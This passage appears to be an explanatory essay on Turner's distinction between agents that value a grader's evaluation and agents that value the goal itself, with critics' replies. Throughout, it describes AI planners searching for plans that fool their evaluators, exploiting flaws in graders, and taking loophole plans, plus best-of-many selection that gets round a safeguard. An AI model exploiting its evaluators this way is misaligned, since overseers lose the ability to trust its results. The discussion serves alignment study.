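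Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work, or about working hard itself. A young child would behave similarly either way. As a child who cares only about her evaluation grows cleverer, it discovers flaws in her judgement and has good reason to exploit them. A child who cares about working hard may misjudge which plan involves the most work, but it has no reason to look for plans that would fool its mother or itself.

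People often compare options without searching for the one that would most impress them. Someone choosing between three research projects may overrate one because of a passing mood, but this is a mild case of the optimizer's curse. Turner argues that an agent able to reflect on its own thinking would keep the curse mild. Such an agent chooses plans by their expected results, and it can predict the results of different ways of searching. It would not search every possible plan for the highest evaluation, because it would see that this is likely to return a plan that fools its judgement.

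This is a real objection to premise 1, because a capable planner might think carefully about a few promising plans instead of comparing every plan it can generate. Such a planner could become more intelligent without its search becoming proportionally wider.

One commenter on Turner's essays asked how the mother is supposed to make her child care about working hard, which is the difficult part of the problem. Others pointed out that an agent that excludes some plans still chooses the best of the rest, and that people who consider only a few options still fall for scams. A wider search makes people more likely to find both unusually good ideas and persuasive bad ones.

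Another reply was that the error may only have moved into the agent's own idea of its goal. Suppose developers want an agent to make diamonds, but training gives it a slightly different idea of what a diamond is. If it finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities, it may see this as a clever way to make more diamonds, while its developers see it as a loophole. The agent isn't trying to fool anyone, but it still tends to choose plans that fit its idea of a diamond and not theirs. Turner's distinction does matter, because this agent has no incentive to widen the difference.

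Some critics also thought Turner too pessimistic about graders. They argued that a good grader could examine the planner's reasoning and training history as well as the finished plan, and reject plans that would make the planner more capable without improving the grader. Turner replied to such proposals that evaluating plans is no longer easier than making them once the planner knows how the grader works and designs plans to exploit it. After a long exchange, Turner and one of the critics seemed to disagree mainly about how much effort each design would take to get right.

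Turner's account of reflection also has a limit, because reflection protects a planner only from the kinds of error it can anticipate, and these may not include the most important ones. In the depot example, a reflective planner could know that high scores are often overestimates and search less widely as a precaution. But to work out that comparing 10,000 routes is worse than comparing 85, it would need to know roughly how often its map is wrong about closed roads and how serious those mistakes are.

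The objection also doesn't cover programs that select plans from outside the agent. A language model may have learned to respect a safeguard for the reasons Turner describes, and may never look for ways to get a high score from an evaluator. But if a developer runs it 10,000 times and keeps the attempt with the highest score, the system as a whole is still searching for high evaluations. The model's training makes forbidden plans rarer among the attempts, but the developer's program alone chooses which attempt to keep.
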